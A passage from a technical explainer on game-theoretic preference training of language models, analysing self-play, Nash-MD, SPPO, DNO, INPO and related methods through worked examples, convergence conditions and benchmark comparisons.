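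Sampling from the mixture requires another approximation. At each token, the software runs both networks on the text so far, takes a weighted average of their logits (the scores from which each network computes its next-token probabilities) and samples from the result. Suppose again that a and b begin with "Yes" and c with "No". The reference policy is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the current policy is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and w is 1/2. Both policies begin with "No" 30 per cent of the time, so the token-by-token mixture does too. The exact mixture begins with "No" 34.5 per cent of the time, because the two policies disagree about what follows "Yes", and a geometric mean is small where its inputs disagree. Token-by-token sampling chooses the first word before it can take that disagreement into account. Munos and colleagues leave the size of this discrepancy to future work. Sampling is also slow, because every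 opponent token requires a pass through both networks.

Nash-EMA-PG instead uses an opponent whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. This requires storing the averaged network, but sampling takes only one pass per token. The method is modeled on fictitious play, and Munos and colleagues treat the averaged weights as a first-order approximation to the average of past policies.

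### The summarisation experiment of 2023

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with short summaries. They trained a three-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and it matched human ratings on about 78 per cent of a high-confidence test set. All the policies started from the same supervised model and trained for 10,000 steps, with τ = 0.008 for the game-based methods. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 sampled pairs for each match-up, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

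| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% | 50% |
| Nash-MD mixture, w = 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD mixture, w = 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nash-MD mixture, w = 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD mixture, w = 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Nash-MD mixture, w = 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Fixed reference policy | 14.8% | 21.1% |
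| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, final weights | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, final weights | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, averaged weights | 51.0% | 48.8% |

The policy trained against the fixed reference beat that reference 94.3 per cent of the time but lost heavily to the other trained policies. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the preference model around one opponent. A small amount of mixing gave the best result, although the dip at w = 0.25 is too large for sampling error in the judging to explain. The table has only one trained model per setting, so differences between training runs could account for part of the pattern.

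Results also changed with the judge. Self-play beat RLHF 74.1 per cent of the time, net of the KL penalties, when the judge was the preference model used in training, but the two were about level when the judge was PaLM 2. The RLHF policy had trained on a separate reward model, so the preference model's judgements may have been biased towards the policies trained on it. Munos and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every game-based method and present the experiment as a demonstration, not a ranking. The comparison remains useful because it changes little besides the opponent, although the models are old and small by current standards.

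### PPO and GRPO as approximate proximal steps

Self-play changes the opponent after every gradient step. A closer approximation to mirror descent holds πₜ fixed for several steps while the trained policy π maximises

average over y from π of [P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ log(πₜ(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π ‖ πₜ)/η.

This is an ordinary RLHF problem in which the bracket is the reward and πₜ replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore list standard reinforcement-learning algorithms among the practical ways to compute a proximal step, although their language-model experiments use a regression loss.

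The first gradient step is the same as a self-play step, because the KL divergence from πₜ has zero gradient at πₜ. The step size η therefore affects only later steps. In the three-response game with η = 1 and no separate pull to the reference, the exact update raises the log-odds of c over b by 0.18. One payoff-gradient step at a learning rate of 1 raises them by 0.062, about a third of that increase, and ten steps with the opponent frozen produce more than nine-tenths of it.

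Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. In its usual form, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, in the direction that the reward favours. This rule, called clipping, constrains the model differently from a KL penalty. If each response were a single token, the exact step with η = 5 would multiply the probability of c by 1.78, while PPO would stop increasing it after multiplying it by 1.2. In a 100-token response, however, a factor of 1.2 at every token would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 80 million. PPO can therefore fall short of the exact step or go far beyond it, and many implementations add a KL penalty.

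Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average. The reward can be a response's win rate against the others in its group. A group of eight gives 28 comparisons, seven for each response, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.19. This error is large for any single prompt but averages out over many. In a group of two, the rewards are p and 1 − p, which differ by 2(p − 1/2), so the update reduces to the pairwise estimator.

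GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which causes a problem in a game. With exact win rates at the starting policy, that standard deviation is 0.095, so the division enlarges the advantages about tenfold. Closer to the equilibrium, the win rates converge, and the division enlarges the remaining differences even more. With sampled comparisons, those differences are increasingly noise, and the updates stay large when they should shrink. Omitting the division avoids this.

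### Training a separate responder

Another option is to train a second policy whose only task is to beat the first. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set up a game in which a Leader writes a response and a Follower reads it before writing its own. With τ_L and τ_F as the two players' penalty weights, the Leader maximises and the Follower minimises

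P(y ≻ y′) + τ_F KL(Follower ‖ its reference) − τ_L KL(Leader ‖ its reference),

averaged over prompts and responses. The Follower is a learned best response, but to the text in front of it instead of to the Leader's whole distribution. Its task for a given text therefore stays the same when the Leader's policy changes.

This extra information also changes the solution. In the three-response game without penalties, the Follower answers a with b, b with c, and c with a. The Leader wins 10 per cent of the time with a or b and 20 per cent with c, so it always writes c. The Nash equilibrium mixture would win only 13.6 per cent of the time against this Follower. Yet "always c" has an exploitability of 0.30 in the original game, where the opponent moves without seeing the response. The Leader's policy loses least to replies tailored to each response, but it may be far from the Nash equilibrium.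 Pásztor and colleagues consider its determinism an advantage where consistency matters.

Their algorithm trains both players by gradient steps on two timescales, so the Follower adapts quickly while the Leader changes slowly. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat policies trained by RLHF and by Nash methods, while the Leader performed about as well as the approximate Nash policy. The Follower also improved the responses of independently trained models without further fine-tuning. It wins partly because it uses more computation at inference, revising a finished draft while the other policies write a single answer. Repeated refinement may not converge when preferences are cyclic. In the three-response game, the third revision returns to the original response.

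### When self-play gradients converge

Tiapkin and colleagues give conditions under which the last policy of self-play gradient training approaches the regularised equilibrium. Their assumptions concern how the weights determine the policy:

- A change in the weights changes the policy's probabilities by at most G times its size.
- The payoff against a fixed opponent is smooth in the weights, with a constant L that limits how quickly its gradient can change.
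- The squared gradient is at least 2m times the regularised exploitability, apart from an error allowance. This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it means that training cannot stall at a policy that remains easy to exploit.
- Any correction applied to the weights after a step, such as clipping them, does not increase exploitability.
- The gradient estimates have limited bias, and their noise falls as the batch grows.

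Tiapkin and colleagues prove that these assumptions hold for softmax tables and for a class of parameterised policies with well-behaved gradients. They have not proved this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

If τm ≥ G² and the gradients are exact, each step with a learning rate of 1/(2L) multiplies exploitability by at most 1 − m/(4L), down to a floor set by the error allowance. The condition on τ arises because a gradient step improves the policy against the old opponent, but exploitability depends on the best response to the new policy. If S is the regularised exploitability, γ the learning rate and g the gradient, then the progress against the old opponent is about γ‖g‖², which is at least γ‖g‖√(2mS) by the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

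The loss from changing opponents is at most half the product of the distance the policy has just moved and its distance from its best response. The policy moves at most γG‖g‖. Its distance from its best response is at most √(2S/τ), because S equals τ times the KL divergence from the policy to its best response. Up to constants, progress therefore exceeds the loss when √m is larger than G/√τ, which is the stated condition. When τ is small, a slightly exploitable policy can be far from its best response, so replacing the opponent can undo more than the step gained.

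Noise makes the moving best response harder to control. In ordinary stochastic training, the damage from noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so shrinking the rate is enough to reduce it. Here the proof leaves a noise term proportional to the learning rate itself, so the variance must shrink too, which requires growing batches. For a softmax table and a single prompt, reaching exploitability ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons and 1/ε updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. With many prompts, the general result is 1/ε⁴ comparisons and 1/ε² updates, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons for many prompts improves to 1/ε² if the reference policy rarely gives any response a tiny probability, but that condition is unrealistic for text.

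Small values of τ can easily violate the condition. For a softmax table, G² is 1/2. With three responses and an error allowance of zero, m is at most τ/3, so τ must be at least 1.22. At τ = 1.22, with the starting policy as reference, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.186, 0.477, 0.336), and its raw exploitability is 0.135, compared with 0.140 initially. With n responses, the minimum τ grows at least as fast as √(n/2), so it would be impractically large for a table of all possible texts. A network with shared weights has different constants, but nobody has measured them for a language model. For comparison, Munos and colleagues trained at τ = 0.008.

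We don't yet know whether the condition is necessary. Tiapkin and colleagues first say that it may be an artefact of the proof, and cite a similar algorithm that doesn't need it when the problem is convex. Later they say that rises in exploitability during Online IPO training directly demonstrate that the condition is necessary. Those rises show that progress can be uneven, but a policy may move away from the equilibrium for a while and still converge.

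In the three-response game, the condition is stricter than necessary, at least near the equilibrium. A linear approximation shows that self-play with exact gradients spirals inwards there for every positive τ if the learning rate is low enough, below about 12 at τ = 0.1 and 1.4 at τ = 0.01. The spiral slows sharply as τ falls. Even at the best learning rate, each step removes about 10 per cent of the remaining distance at τ = 0.1 and only 0.1 per cent at τ = 0.01. With noisy gradients, such slow progress would be hard to distinguish from cycling.

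## Fitting the updated policy by regression

Policy-gradient training moves towards the mirror-descent policy without ever using a formula for it. Several other methods start from the formula and train the network to match it. In the unregularised game, taking logarithms of the mirror-descent step gives

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z.

The left side is the log-ratio of response y, which we can compute for any sampled response by running it through the network being trained and a frozen copy of the old one. The right side depends only on the old policy and the preferences. Improving the policy therefore becomes a regression problem, in which we sample responses, compute a target for each, and adjust the weights until the log-ratios match their targets. In the three-response game with η = 1, the targets are −0.115 for a, −0.045 for b and 0.135 for c.

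A network that matched the target for every response would also give the right probability to every next token. But the target contains the win rate and log Z. Some methods estimate the win rate and either approximate log Z or cancel it. Others train directly on yes/no judgements of pairs.

### Estimating win rates from a few samples

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced a method known as SPPO, which works in rounds. The current policy πₜ writes K responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares every response with every other. The estimated win rate of a response, P̂(y ≻ πₜ), is its average over all K opponents, including itself, which counts as a tie. Training then minimises the average of

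[log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)]²,

and the fitted policy becomes πₜ for the next round. The constant η/2 has replaced log Z. A response that ties with the policy keeps its probability, while better responses gain and worse ones lose.

Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. They compared responses using PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that returns probabilities. Five responses need only ten comparisons, but the resulting win-rate estimates are rough. In the three-response game, response c has a true win rate of 0.64 against the starting policy. An estimate from comparing c with itself and four sampled opponents averages 0.612, because the tie with itself pulls the estimate towards one half. Its standard error is about 0.11.

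At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so a descent step on the loss moves the weights along the average of (P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2) ∇ log π(y), multiplied by 2η. This is the REINFORCE policy-gradient direction for beating πₜ. Wu and colleagues call the method semi-online because it samples responses once per round instead of at every gradient step. They also describe the constant as a baseline that reduces noise and need not equal log Z exactly. This holds at the first step if the responses are ordinary samples from πₜ, for the same reason that REINFORCE can subtract 1/2. Later in the round, however, the constant affects where training ends up.

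### The error in the constant

The error is log Z − η/2. Because a policy ties with itself, the average win rate of its own responses is exactly one half, and the error can be written as

e(η) = log of the average of exp(η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)), over y drawn from πₜ.

In the proof of a bound on KL divergence, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, differentiate a function of this form twice, and the same calculation works here. At η = 0, both e and its first derivative are zero. The second derivative is the variance of the win rates under the policy that an exact step of size η would produce. A variance is never negative, so neither is the error, and for small η

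e(η) ≈ η² × (variance of the win rates under πₜ)/2.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4 and the error is at most η²/8. In the three-response game the variance is 0.0091, and the approximation gives errors of 0.005 at η = 1 and 0.46 at η = 10. The exact values are close to these:

| η | log Z | η/2 | Sum of the target probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 1.005 |
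| 10 | 5.48 | 5 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 638.8 | 500 | about 10^60 |

The last column shows the practical effect. Subtracting too small a constant makes every target too high, so the probabilities the targets imply add up to more than one and no policy can match them all. If training reaches the minimum of the loss, each log-ratio falls short of its target by an amount proportional to π(y)/πₜ(y). The shortfall is therefore largest for the responses whose probability grows by the largest factor, and the fitted step is shorter than the exact one.

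At η = 1 the exact and fitted policies agree to three decimal places. At η = 10 the exact policy is (0.041, 0.207, 0.752) and the fitted one is (0.061, 0.285, 0.654). The fitted step is shorter, which helps in this case because the exact step overshoots. Exploitability is 0.096 after the fitted step and 0.143 after the exact one.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant with two extreme cases. If a single fair coin toss permanently settles the preference between each pair of responses, log Z approaches η/2 as the number of responses grows. If the judge ranks all responses strictly, log Z approaches log((exp(η) − 1)/η), which is 0.54 at η = 1 and about 993 at η = 1,000. They chose η/2 because cyclic preferences had motivated the method, and they suggest tuning the coefficient as an alternative. When η is large, even the coin-toss case needs many responses for log Z to be close to η/2. A win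 rate averaged over K coin tosses has a variance of about 1/(4K), so the error is roughly η²/(8K). At η = 1,000, reducing the error to 1 takes about 125,000 responses.

The experiments used η = 1,000. In the three-response game, the constant η/2 then gives targets of −110 for a, −40 for b and +140 for c, although c starts with a probability of 0.3, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 1.2. With the exact log Z, the targets would be −249, −179 and +1.2, and nearly all the training signal would push the losing responses down. The constant η/2 divides the signal between raising winners and lowering losers. This may well be useful, but at such a large η, little of the benefit would come from approximating the partition function.

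### Differences between estimated win rates

Subtracting the target equation for one response from the equation for another removes log Z altogether:

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′)/πₜ(y′)) = η[P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)].

REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) fits the left side to the right side by least squares. Wu et al. describe it as very similar to SPPO, except that REBEL cancels log Z while SPPO replaces it with η/2.

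Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues in the same year, uses a cross-entropy loss. Write D for the difference between the two win rates, D_π for the difference between the two log-ratios divided by η, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the logistic function. In the form that Tsai and colleagues give, translated into the notation used here, DNO minimises the average of

−σ(D) log σ(D_π) − σ(−D) log σ(−D_π).

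A cross-entropy between two yes/no probabilities is smallest when they are equal, which requires D_π = D and so recovers the exact update. In the three-response game, the judge prefers c to b 90 per cent of the time, but D for this pair is 0.18 and σ(D) is 0.545, because the target measures how much better c does than b against the whole policy. Since D lies between −1 and 1, the target probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The practical variant of DNO drops these soft targets and applies the DPO loss to pairs with a clear winner and loser.

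Rosset and colleagues bound the error of the theoretical version, measured as the average squared total-variation distance between the fitted policy and the exact update. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. According to Tsai and colleagues, the bound depends on the number of samples, the size of the policy class, a boundedness constant, and a concentrability coefficient, which measures how badly the training data cover the responses that matter. The bound also assumes realizability, and it is informative only when the concentrability coefficient is small.

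A second result concerns how much an exact step improves the policy. Keeping πₜ unchanged gives a win rate of one half against πₜ and incurs no KL penalty. The mirror-descent policy maximises the penalised win rate, so it must do at least as well, which means that

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ)/η.

In the three-response game with η = 1, this guarantees a win rate of 50.5 per cent, and the actual rate is 50.9 per cent. A regression error can easily cancel this gain, because a total-variation error of δ can change a win rate by up to δ. The fitted policy is therefore certain to beat its predecessor only if δ is below 0.009. Even if each policy beats its predecessor, the sequence may move away from the equilibrium, as exact mirror descent does in this game.

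### Training on yes/no labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, handles the regularised game, where the exact step starts from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. Define

f(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) − ητ log π_ref(y).

This is a log-ratio with the mixture as its denominator, apart from a normalising constant. For the exact updated policy, f(y) equals η P(y ≻ πₜ) minus a constant, and the constant cancels when one response is subtracted from another. INPO takes a pair of responses, asks the judge for a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and minimises

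[f(y_w) − f(y_l) − η/2]².

(Zhang and colleagues use η for the inverse of the step size.) When ητ = 1, the current policy drops out of f, and the loss becomes the IPO loss that Calandriello and colleagues study, with a target gap of 1/(2τ) between winner and loser. IPO thus fits the regularised best response, while INPO includes πₜ in the denominator and so fits a shorter step towards it.

The target for a single pair can differ from the value the update needs, even when averaged over many labels from the judge. For a pair (y, y′), the average target for f(y) − f(y′) is η(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2), which depends only on how the two responses do against each other. The update needs η times the difference between their win rates against πₜ. In the three-response game, the average target for c and b is 0.4η, but the correct value is 0.18η. For c and a, the average target is −0.3η and the correct value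 is 0.25η, so even the signs differ.

The head-to-head targets also contradict one another. Under them, b should rise by 0.4η relative to a, c by 0.4η relative to b, and a by 0.3η relative to c. Differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 1.1η. The least-squares solution is a compromise, and it equals the mirror-descent step exactly if the pairs appear in the right proportions.

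To prove this, let q(y, y′) be the frequency of the pair in the training data, counted symmetrically, and treat the values of f as free up to a common constant, as they are in a table. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each f(y) is zero, so for every y

Σ q(y, y′) [f(y) − f(y′) − η(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)] = 0,

with the sum running over y′. If both responses come independently from the current policy, q(y, y′) is πₜ(y)πₜ(y′). Dividing by πₜ(y) turns the sum into an average over opponents drawn from πₜ, and the average of P(y ≻ y′) over those opponents is the win rate P(y ≻ πₜ). The condition becomes

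f(y) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) + a constant,

which is the exact update. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result by showing that the two losses differ only by a constant.

Independent sampling is also necessary if the method is to work for every possible set of preferences. Take three different responses y, u and v, and raise P(u ≻ v) by a small amount ε. The win rate of u rises by επₜ(v) and that of v falls by επₜ(u). Nothing else in the equation for y changes, so the correct update can satisfy the equation before and after only if

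q(y, u) πₜ(v) = q(y, v) πₜ(u).

The opponents of y must therefore appear in proportion to their probabilities under πₜ. Since this holds for every y and q is symmetric, the frequency of each pair of different responses must be proportional to πₜ(y)πₜ(y′). Developers can discard pairs of identical responses, which contribute nothing to the gradient, but they can change the other proportions only if P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 always equals a score for y minus a score for y′. The head-to-head targets are then consistent with one another, and regression on any set of pairs that links all the responses gives the correct updated policy.

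Suppose the training data contain only the pairs (a, b) and (b, c). The policy can now meet both targets exactly. Its log-ratio for b rises by 0.4η relative to a, and its log-ratio for c rises by 0.4η relative to b. The log-ratio of c then exceeds that of a by 0.8η instead of the correct 0.25η, because the data contain no comparison of a with c, which a usually wins. With η = 1 and no pull to the reference, the fitted policy is (0.124, 0.462, 0.414), which raises exploitability from 0.140 to 0.148. The exact step would have lowered it to 0.138.

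Equal numbers of all three pairs give a difference of 0.067η, which is correct for an opponent that writes each response a third of the time. In general, pairs drawn independently from another policy give win rates against that policy. Training on data from an earlier round therefore teaches the model to beat an earlier opponent.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not meet the sampling condition. For each prompt they generated eight responses, used a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair if the best also won the direct comparison. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs would take 28. The proof does not cover pairs selected this way, so the exact update is no longer guaranteed to minimize the loss. SPPO is less sensitive to this kind of selection because it sets a target for each response separately. Choosing the best and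 worst of five responses changes how often a response appears in training but not its target.

Wu and colleagues also object that pairwise losses can widen the gap between winner and loser without making the winner more probable, an objection that Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) repeat in *RSPO*. Suppose a model with η = 1 is trained only on the correct target for c and b, a difference of 0.18. The policy (0.500, 0.291, 0.209) meets this target exactly, although the probability of c has fallen from 0.3 to 0.209. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof that the exact update is the only minimiser of their loss, because the proof concerns a loss that covers every pair of responses. If all the differences are known, only one policy matches them, since probabilities must add to one. With one pair per prompt, most differences are unknown, and the outcome depends on how the network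 generalises. SPPO gives the winner and the loser separate targets, which determine the probabilities of those two responses but not of the rest.

### When η stops setting the step

An error of d in an estimated win rate shifts the regression's log-ratio target by ηd, where η is the step size. At η = 1, the standard error of 0.11 for response c changes its intended probability by about 12 per cent. At η = 1,000, the same error moves the target by 112, which changes the intended probability by a factor of about 10^49. At that step size, a judge with a bias of 0.01 towards some style of answer would raise the target for such answers by 10, multiplying their intended probability by 22,000. Random errors partly cancel when the network generalises across prompts, but bias does not.

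INPO uses a smaller but still extreme step size. Zhang and colleagues searched over five values, equivalent to step sizes from 10 to 500, and chose η = 200, which made the target gap between every winner and loser 100. Matching that target would multiply the odds of the winner over the loser by about 10^43 in a single round, relative to the mixture of the current and reference policies.

No trained model could fully meet such targets. With five responses, an estimated win rate is at most 0.9, so SPPO's largest target is 400. A 300-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of −107, so its log-ratio can rise by at most 107, at which point the model would write that response every time. The log-ratio of a losing response can fall without limit, so full optimisation could make that response almost impossible. Training to the minimum of the loss would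 bring each round close to an unregularised best response, which in the three-response game means writing c every time.

Training stops long before the log-ratios reach their targets. While they remain far below those targets, the bracket in the SPPO loss is nearly equal to −η(P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2), and the gradient is almost the plain policy gradient multiplied by 2η. The part of the loss meant to hold the policy near πₜ has hardly any effect at this stage, and doubling η doubles the gradient without changing its direction. Adam and similar optimisers, which are standard for language models, divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so doubling η barely changes the size of the updates. How far the policy moves then depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates.

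The training schedule that Wu and colleagues report fits this explanation. They planned each round for 18 epochs, or passes through the data, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but kept the model from the end of the first epoch. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the schedule, or 1.8 epochs, so the model they kept had never trained at the full rate. With about 20,000 prompts and batches of 64, it had received roughly 300 updates. Stopping early limits the distance from πₜ much as a small η would, but it does not guarantee that each response's probability changes in the same proportion as in the exact step.

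Wu and colleagues found similar evidence when they estimated win rates from only the selected winner and loser instead of all five responses. This makes the estimates noisier and also shrinks the targets, because half of each estimate comes from comparing a response with itself, which counts as a tie. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, was 28.3 per cent with two responses and 28.5 with five. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates. The result would also be expected if the exact size of the target hardly mattered. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how far the log-ratios moved, which would help to settle the question.

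The convergence theorems provide little information about training at these settings. SPPO's theorem covers the average policy and lets η shrink in proportion to 1/√T as the number of rounds T grows. At η = 1,000, the inequality in its proof cannot guarantee an exploitability below 0.4995, however long training lasts, and the maximum possible is 0.5. Guaranteeing 0.05 would require η of about 0.2 or less. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy of the exact INPO update converges, with a step size that shrinks over time and a bound on the KL divergence of at least 32/(τ²(T + 1)). Their experiments used τ = 0.0017 and three rounds, which gives a bound of about 2.9 million.

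### Benchmark results

The main published comparisons use models of seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4 models judge the answers on all three benchmarks below. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, report win rates against a GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

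| Source and starting model | Benchmark | Before training | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 28.5% | – |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.6% | – | – | 23.3% | – |
| | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.09 | – | 7.59 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B after supervised training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.0% | 28.5% | – | 32.8% | 42.6% |
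| | Arena-Hard | 10.2% | 29.6% | – | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| | MT-Bench | 7.52 | 8.29 | – | 8.26 | 8.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.8% | 35.4% | – | 39.2% | 41.8% |
| | Arena-Hard | 21.2% | 37.1% | – | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| | MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.35 | – | 8.42 | 8.43 |

In the 2024 experiments, SPPO improved on AlpacaEval in every round, while iterative IPO peaked after the first round and iterative DPO after the second. SPPO's lead was less clear when the judge was PairRM, the preference model that defined the game during training. Under PairRM, SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds and lost to it in the third. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to PairRM's preference for long answers, which IPO exploited. IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters by the third round, compared with 2,163 for SPPO. If they are right, IPO was better at the game defined by PairRM,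 and SPPO did better on AlpacaEval because it exploited PairRM less.

In results published in 2025, INPO beat SPPO on AlpacaEval by nearly ten points when training started from the supervised model, but by less than three when it started from the instruction-tuned one. The pull towards the reference policy explains little of the larger lead, since INPO still scored 41.6 per cent without it. The source of the judgements mattered more. INPO's score fell to 37.6 per cent when a Bradley–Terry reward model replaced the preference model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in estimated win rates may hold SPPO back, but they did not test this separately from the other differences between the two methods.

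SPPO has no term that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy. Tang and colleagues' RSPO adds one by including a penalty λR(π, π_ref) in the loss, where R can be any of several measures of distance. They first ran SPPO for nine rounds on Mistral-7B and found that the policy from the third round was best, scoring 29.2 per cent on AlpacaEval. With a combination of KL(π ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π) as the penalty, RSPO reached 35.4 per cent in three rounds. Most of the gain came from KL(π ‖ π_ref), which reached 34.2 per cent alone and also made the responses more varied. KL(π_ref ‖ π) made them shorter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised the score from 38.8 to 43.7 per cent. The comparison favours RSPO because Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty for each starting model but ran SPPO with its default settings.

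It is unclear why the penalty helps so much. For Mistral-7B, the penalty weights were 0.5 for KL(π ‖ π_ref) and 0.1 for the other divergence. If η was still 1,000, a weight of λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = λ/(2η) = 0.00025, based on a comparison of gradients at the start of a round. This is about a thirtieth of the value that Munos and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues' convergence theorem would also not cover these weights, because it requires η to be no larger than the penalty weight.

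SPPO's gains have not appeared in every replication. Tsai and colleagues ran it on the same prompts and tuned only the learning rate, and their trained models performed worse than the starting model. They draw no conclusion about the method from these runs.

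## Training on clear winners and losers only

Many training pipelines look for pairs in which one response is clearly better, label it the winner, and train the policy to prefer it to the loser. This takes far fewer judgements than estimating a regression target for each response or pair, but the label records only which response won.

### One round of DNO-Prct

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, give a practical version of their theoretical algorithm, called DNO-Prct. In their main experiment, each round uses about 20,000 prompts. The current policy, or student, writes five responses to each prompt, and a stronger model, the teacher, writes a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo is both the teacher and the judge. It reads all six responses side by side and scores each on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness and conciseness.

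Only a response that scores 5 or 6 can be a winner. The loser must score at least two points less than the winner, or at least one point less if the winner came from the student. Suppose the teacher's response scores 6 and the student's five score 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Eight of the 15 possible pairs qualify for training: four with the teacher's response as the winner and four with the student's best response as the winner. A prompt with no response scoring at least 5 contributes no pairs, so the hardest prompts tend to drop out.

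The training set also includes old pairs, up to 30 per cent of those from the previous round and 15 per cent of those from the round before. This data look-back is intended to keep the student from returning to earlier faults. The student then trains for at most one epoch on the DPO loss,

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/πₜ(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ is the loser and β is a positive constant. Ordinary DPO measures log-ratios against a fixed reference policy. DNO-Prct measures them against the current policy πₜ, so nothing in the loss holds the student near the model it started from.

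### Replacing the soft target with a label

DNO's theoretical loss uses a soft target of σ(D), where D is the difference in win rates. This target never exceeds 0.73, whereas the DPO loss sets it to exactly one. Rosset and colleagues close this gap by multiplying both D and the model's prediction of D by a constant, written κ here. The exact mirror-descent step still minimises the loss, but the target becomes σ(κD), which approaches one as κ grows.

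Wide margins allow a smaller κ. A target of 0.99 requires κD to be about 4.6, so a pair with D = 0.5 needs κ = 9.2. In the three-response game, c and b differ by only 0.18, so they need κ = 26. Rosset and colleagues filter for wide margins because a larger κ weakens their bound on the error from finite data.

This argument also implies a very large step size. The DPO coefficient β corresponds to κ/η, and Rosset and colleagues set it to 0.1 or 0.05. With κ = 9.2 and β = 0.1, the step size η is 92. In the three-response game, an exact step of that size would be almost an unregularised best response.

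Early in training, targets of 0.99 and one have nearly the same effect, but they lead to different policies if training continues. With β = 0.1 and a target of 0.99, the loss is smallest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 46. With a target of one, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes, so early stopping keeps the student near πₜ, as it does with SPPO.

Tsai and colleagues add that a wide gap on a rating scale is not a calibrated difference in win rates. They also note that varying β at a fixed margin would test the scaling argument, but they did not run this test.

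### Preference sizes, cycles and sampling

Hard labels discard the strength of a preference. At the start of a round, every log-ratio is zero, so each pair's gradient is proportional to its target minus one half. With κ = 9.2, soft targets would give weights of 0.49, 0.34 and 0.16 to pairs with win-rate differences of 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. Hard labels give all three pairs a weight of 0.50.

Filtering out the narrowest wins also removes information needed for the update. If we keep only pairs with a difference of at least 0.2 in the three-response game, only the pair of c and a remains. In a softmax table, training on that pair raises the logit of c, lowers the logit of a by the same amount and leaves b unchanged. The log-odds of c over b and of b over a therefore rise equally, whereas the exact step would raise them by 0.18η and 0.07η respectively.

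Giving each response a single score also rules out cycles among the candidates for a prompt. This does no harm within one round, because the exact update also ranks responses on a single scale, their win rates against the current policy. The cycle appears when that ranking changes between rounds. In the three-response game, c ranks first against the starting policy, but a ranks first once the policy writes mostly c. If the judge scored each response on its own merits and always put c first, training would become ordinary reward maximisation and keep moving towards a policy that always writes c.

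It is unclear how much real ratings depend on the current policy. In Rosset and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds as the student improved. GPT-4 Turbo may have scored each response relative to the others in the query, which would make the ratings more like win rates. But each round used different prompts, so harder prompts could equally explain the fall.

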